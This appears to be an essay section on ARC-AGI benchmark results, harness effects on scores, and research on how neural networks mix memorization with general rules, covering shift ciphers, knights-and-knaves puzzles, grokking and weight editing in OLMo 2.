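*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available LLM. Several copies of the model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another inspects and revises their solutions. This is recognizably Greenblatt's approach, but the models work persistently on a few programs instead of making thousands of independent attempts.

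### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

In ARC-AGI-3's games, a player has to discover the goal and the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model can lose points for wasted moves even if it finishes the game. The best model scored 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that much of the problem came from the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it.

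Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a harness called Schema. It has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. The weights stay the same. All three harnesses were tried with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

| Harness | Score |
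|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and old moves summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Schema's score is slightly inflated because the researchers reran games with poor results at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the same network can look incapable or nearly perfect on the same games.

In his reply to OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. This distinction seems right if the aim is to find out how a system copes with something its designers did not prepare for. A person who builds a harness around the idea that each game has discoverable rules has already done some of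 the thinking for the system.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, respectively. Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with very similar settings from OpenAI, and that was on the public games, where Sol did better than on the hidden ones. Most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must therefore come from the newer model.

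So it makes little sense to ask about the network's ability independently of any harness. A person who forgot every thought after each move would play badly too, and nobody would judge their intelligence by that. A score measures the model and harness together, so the useful comparison changes one while holding the other fixed. The same is true of Greenblatt's experiment, where GPT-4o's score rose from about 5% to 43% without any change to its weights.

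Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training of its weights on the test games. It learns by recording confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in its own files. Greenblatt's conclusion that LLMs can learn at runtime looks much better supported now than in 2024, when the learning was so weak that he had to argue for it by elimination.

ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" (quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*). The observation supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful for such tasks. It equally supports the expectation that trained networks would learn to produce the symbols themselves,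 which is closer to what Patel had suggested.

### Three fast rises

The same pattern has now occurred three times:

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Patel's side sees this as the progress he predicted, and it has sped up. Models took years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 but only about six months on ARC-AGI-3. On this view, if models could only retrieve stored programs, each new kind of puzzle should have taken them about as long as the one before.

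Those who share Chollet's view can answer that developers have become faster at preparing for his tests. All four major American laboratories were reporting ARC scores by 2025, and each new version gives them public examples to practise on. ARC Prize (2026) says that the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games "can't be memorized", which is true of the individual games, but a model can still become familiar with the genre. The score increases also followed changes in method, which Chollet had said would be necessary.

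The low starting scores are weaker evidence of a ceiling on models' abilities than they seem. ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for the AI of the day, so scores on a new version will start near zero as long as such tasks exist. Chollet wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create such tasks any more. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test the invention of new ideas, which many people also find hard. To learn how models handle real novelty, it would help to use tasks that the designers chose without first checking which ones current models fail, and to score models trained before the format was published.

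## Experiments on how stored answers and general rules mix in one network

Scores alone cannot separate recall from reasoning, so researchers have varied one feature of a simple task at a time, altered puzzles after training, and examined the networks' weights.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher, or Caesar cipher, moves every letter of a message the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 9, CAT becomes LJC. To decode it, a reader counts back nine places from each letter:

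```
L → C
J → A
C → T   (after A, the count continues from Z)
```

Chollet told Patel in 2024 that LLMs could decode Caesar ciphers with shifts of 3 or 5, which are common in online examples, but would fail with a shift of 9. He took this to mean that they had memorized specific cases of the algorithm and not its general form. If they had learned the general form, he said, the size of the shift would not matter, because a larger shift does not make the problem more complex.

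That last step is doubtful. A computer program subtracts 9 as easily as 3, but anyone who counts one letter at a time has more chances to slip at the larger shift. If each one-place move goes wrong 1% of the time, a seven-letter word comes out right about 81% of the time at a shift of 3 and only 53% at a shift of 9, with no memorization involved.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated the effect of familiarity from that of the number of steps. They asked GPT-4 and two other models of the time to decode seven-letter strings at all 25 shifts, from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The most informative shift is 13, which is by far the most common in online text because forums use it to hide spoilers. It also takes the most counting, since a solver can undo a larger shift by going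 forward (one place for a shift of 25), so it would be the hardest shift if only the number of steps mattered.

When GPT-4 answered directly, it got nothing right at most shifts, which fits Chollet's description. A prompt that showed it how to write out one decoded letter per line raised its average accuracy to 32%. Accuracy then fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25. It also depended heavily on whether the answer was a likely word:

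| Shift | Likely words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 8% |
| 13 | 70% | 26% |

GPT-4 did better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4, although 13 takes more than three times as much counting. This is good evidence of memorization. GPT-4 can hardly have memorized "xcbrouw" as an answer, but it may have stored which letter replaces which at a shift of 13. The decline in its performance over the other shifts looks more like the result of a general procedure that it ran with frequent errors.

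Both influences could affect a single answer. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 made a mistake in its written steps but still gave the right word for 55 of the 100 likely words, compared with 34 at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 the model had a second route, straight from the coded word to the answer, which could correct faulty steps. The preference for likely words also caused errors. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 21 nonsense strings, but then gave a different final answer for 14 of them.

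GPT-4 was nearly perfect at every shift when the researchers replaced letters with numbers and put the formula in the prompt. So it could run the general procedure reliably in at least one form, though this doesn't show that it could have found the procedure by itself.

Reasoning models soon did better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview of OpenAI's o1 on shift ciphers. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. With likely answers, it was about as accurate at the rare shift of 12 as at 13, but it wrote far more reasoning at 12. With less likely answers, it was less accurate at 12 than at 13.

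A newer result contradicts Chollet's specific claim. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. With a plain step-by-step prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, got 98.4% right at its highest effort setting. It made ten errors in 625 words, so it must have decoded at least 15 of the 25 words at a shift of 9. GPT-4o got 79.5% right, so it could still have failed completely at a few shifts. All the words were likely ones, so the test doesn't show how much the probability of the answer still matters.

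### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one such puzzle, Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had lied, so Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave," he can't be lying, because then both would be knights. So Bob is a knight and Ann is a knave. A model that repeated its memorized answer to the first puzzle would misidentify both people in the second.

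Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used changes like this to measure memorization. They trained two LLMs, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight, and then altered the training puzzles. Their score is:

memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

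If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 54 of those after the change, its score is 0.36.

Both models learned to solve nearly all of the easier training puzzles. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorization score reached about 0.5. Changing a puzzle's logic lowered the models' accuracy more than changing its wording. The models solved almost none of the puzzles when the researchers swapped the roles so that knights lied, which suggests that they kept applying the usual meaning of "knight".

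As training went on, the memorization score and accuracy on unseen puzzles both rose, while the share of solved training puzzles that a small change could break fell. The score is that share multiplied by accuracy on the training puzzles, so it can rise even as the share falls. A model that solves 30% of its training puzzles and fails 90% of those after a small change scores 0.27. If it later solves all of them and fails half after a small change, it scores 0.5, although its solutions have become more robust.

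Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. GPT-4o mini, trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. There are about 10^24 possible puzzles of that size, so the model cannot have stored the answers to more than a tiny fraction. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake, though some people's roles in those answers were still correct. GPT-4o mini did not improve when trained this way.

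A model that reasons correctly but unreliably will also fail on many altered puzzles, especially long ones, and the memorization score counts those failures as memorization. However, memorization scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on the unseen test puzzles, and unreliable reasoning alone would not cause that difference. The experiment still cannot show that either model would invent a method for an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, because both were trained on this kind.

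### Grokking

In 2024, Patel cited grokking as evidence that neural networks have a memorization regime and a generalization regime. He said a network learning modular addition first memorizes its examples, then learns the skill with more training. Chollet replied that this was an old phenomenon. He said a network can begin with a list of inputs and outputs and keep pruning it into something simpler, and that the shortest program that fits the data generalizes best. He called this process "memorization plus regularization", where regularization means any pressure towards simpler solutions. When Patel asked whether that was just generalization, Chollet agreed that it leads to generalization.

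Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already examined the inner workings of such a network. It was trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. They used 113 in place of 12, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

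The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. If one step is 1/113 of a turn, 55 and 71 are at about 175° and 226°, which add up to 401°. That is the same as 41°, the angle for 13. On this circle, 13 would score 1, but 12 and 14 are only 3° away and would score 0.998, a difference too small to separate them reliably. The network therefore uses five circles with different step sizes. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

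The network developed this procedure long before its test scores improved. To track it, Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' contribution from the output and measured the error on the training pairs. That error kept rising between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, so the network was increasingly relying on rotation even for pairs it had already memorized. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that test accuracy hardly changed during this period because the memorized part still added noise to the answers for new pairs.

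Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks all the weights, then removed the memorized answers. It favours rotation because rotation needs less total weight than a long list of answers. Test accuracy jumped once the memorized answers were mostly gone.

Chollet was right that regularization matters, since the networks did not grok without it. His idea that training prunes a list of stored answers into a rule fits less well, because the rule developed alongside the list and then replaced it. Removing the five circles from the trained network reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. Calling this memorization makes sense only in Chollet's broad use of the word, which covers any learned algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change from list to rule as a move to "principled understanding".

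The experiment is weaker evidence for Patel's position on the larger question. The network was trained on nearly a third of all possible cases, and it cannot accept a number above 112. On Chollet's scale this is local generalization, which he has always said such networks could achieve.

A network can also generalize from a much smaller share of the possible cases. *ALICE* (2025) trained a small network to solve ciphers in which any letter can stand for any other, which allows about 4 × 10^26 keys. The network fitted its examples but failed on new keys when its training data contained 1,000 keys, and was nearly perfect on new keys when it contained 1,500. Like the CompressARC result, this counts against Chollet's claim that networks need dense examples, although the task was still the one the network had trained on.

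*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still supports the view that the rule forms gradually. It also describes later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. That theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorizing when training continues on too few examples.

### Removing the weights used for recitation

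In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar separation in OLMo 2, a working language model with 7 billion weights. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when its weights change slightly in a particular direction.

Suppose one nudge raises the error by 1 on each of 1,000 texts, and another raises it by 50 on only one, a memorized text. Averaged over all the texts, the second nudge adds only 0.05 to the error, compared with 1 for the first. Directions that many texts depend on therefore have high average curvature, while directions that serve only a few passages look almost flat. The researchers removed the flattest components from parts of three of the model's 32 layers. The method did not require a list of passages to erase, though the researchers used known memorized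 passages to choose the layers.

Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4% of them, and 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
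| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The position of arithmetic is surprising because addition is a standard example of rule-following. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized individual sums or used a precise procedure that few other tasks share, because their method finds components with narrow uses, whether or not they store answers. Accuracy also fell far more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% for companies' chief executives but changed by only a few points for the most common kinds of fact.

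The logic result is partly an artefact of low starting scores. The original model got 34.8% on a task about tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing gives about 33%, so it had little ability to lose. Other logic results are more convincing. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false expressions and stayed at about 82% on puzzles about who is lying. These tasks may still depend on stored procedures common to many texts, so the results do not show that the model builds new procedures.

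The same researchers ran a cleaner test on an image classifier they had trained with random labels on 10% of its images. It could fit those labels only by memorizing them. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. So for most of these images, the network could already work out the true label, but the memorized label had been overriding it.

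*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports the link between curvature and memorization in image generators. It measures how the error changes when the image changes, not the weights. The curvature for training images separates from that for new images when a model starts to memorize. But the measure cannot show how often a model reproduces a particular image, and it peaks when memorization is already well advanced.

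### From these networks to current models

In each of the four experiments, a single network used both recall and more general processing. In the addition network, these are two distinct mechanisms, and one gradually takes over from the other. In OLMo 2, the researchers found components ranging from widely shared to very specialized, with no obvious boundary. A language model may therefore have many overlapping mechanisms rather than just two.

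It is less clear how much of this holds for the models of late 2026. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer doing one task, and their measures apply only to that task. The logic puzzle experiments and the weight edit used small or older models, and the cipher scores changed greatly within a year. The exact percentages are out of date, and even the ranking of abilities in OLMo 2 could differ in a model trained much more on arithmetic.

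Some evidence from inside language models bears more directly on Chollet's question of whether they can assemble something new. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had to infer from examples that every sum should be one too high. The researchers traced a mechanism that adds this unexpected step to the model's ordinary addition. The model did more than retrieve a stored procedure, because it modified the procedure to fit the prompt, though adding one is a very small modification.
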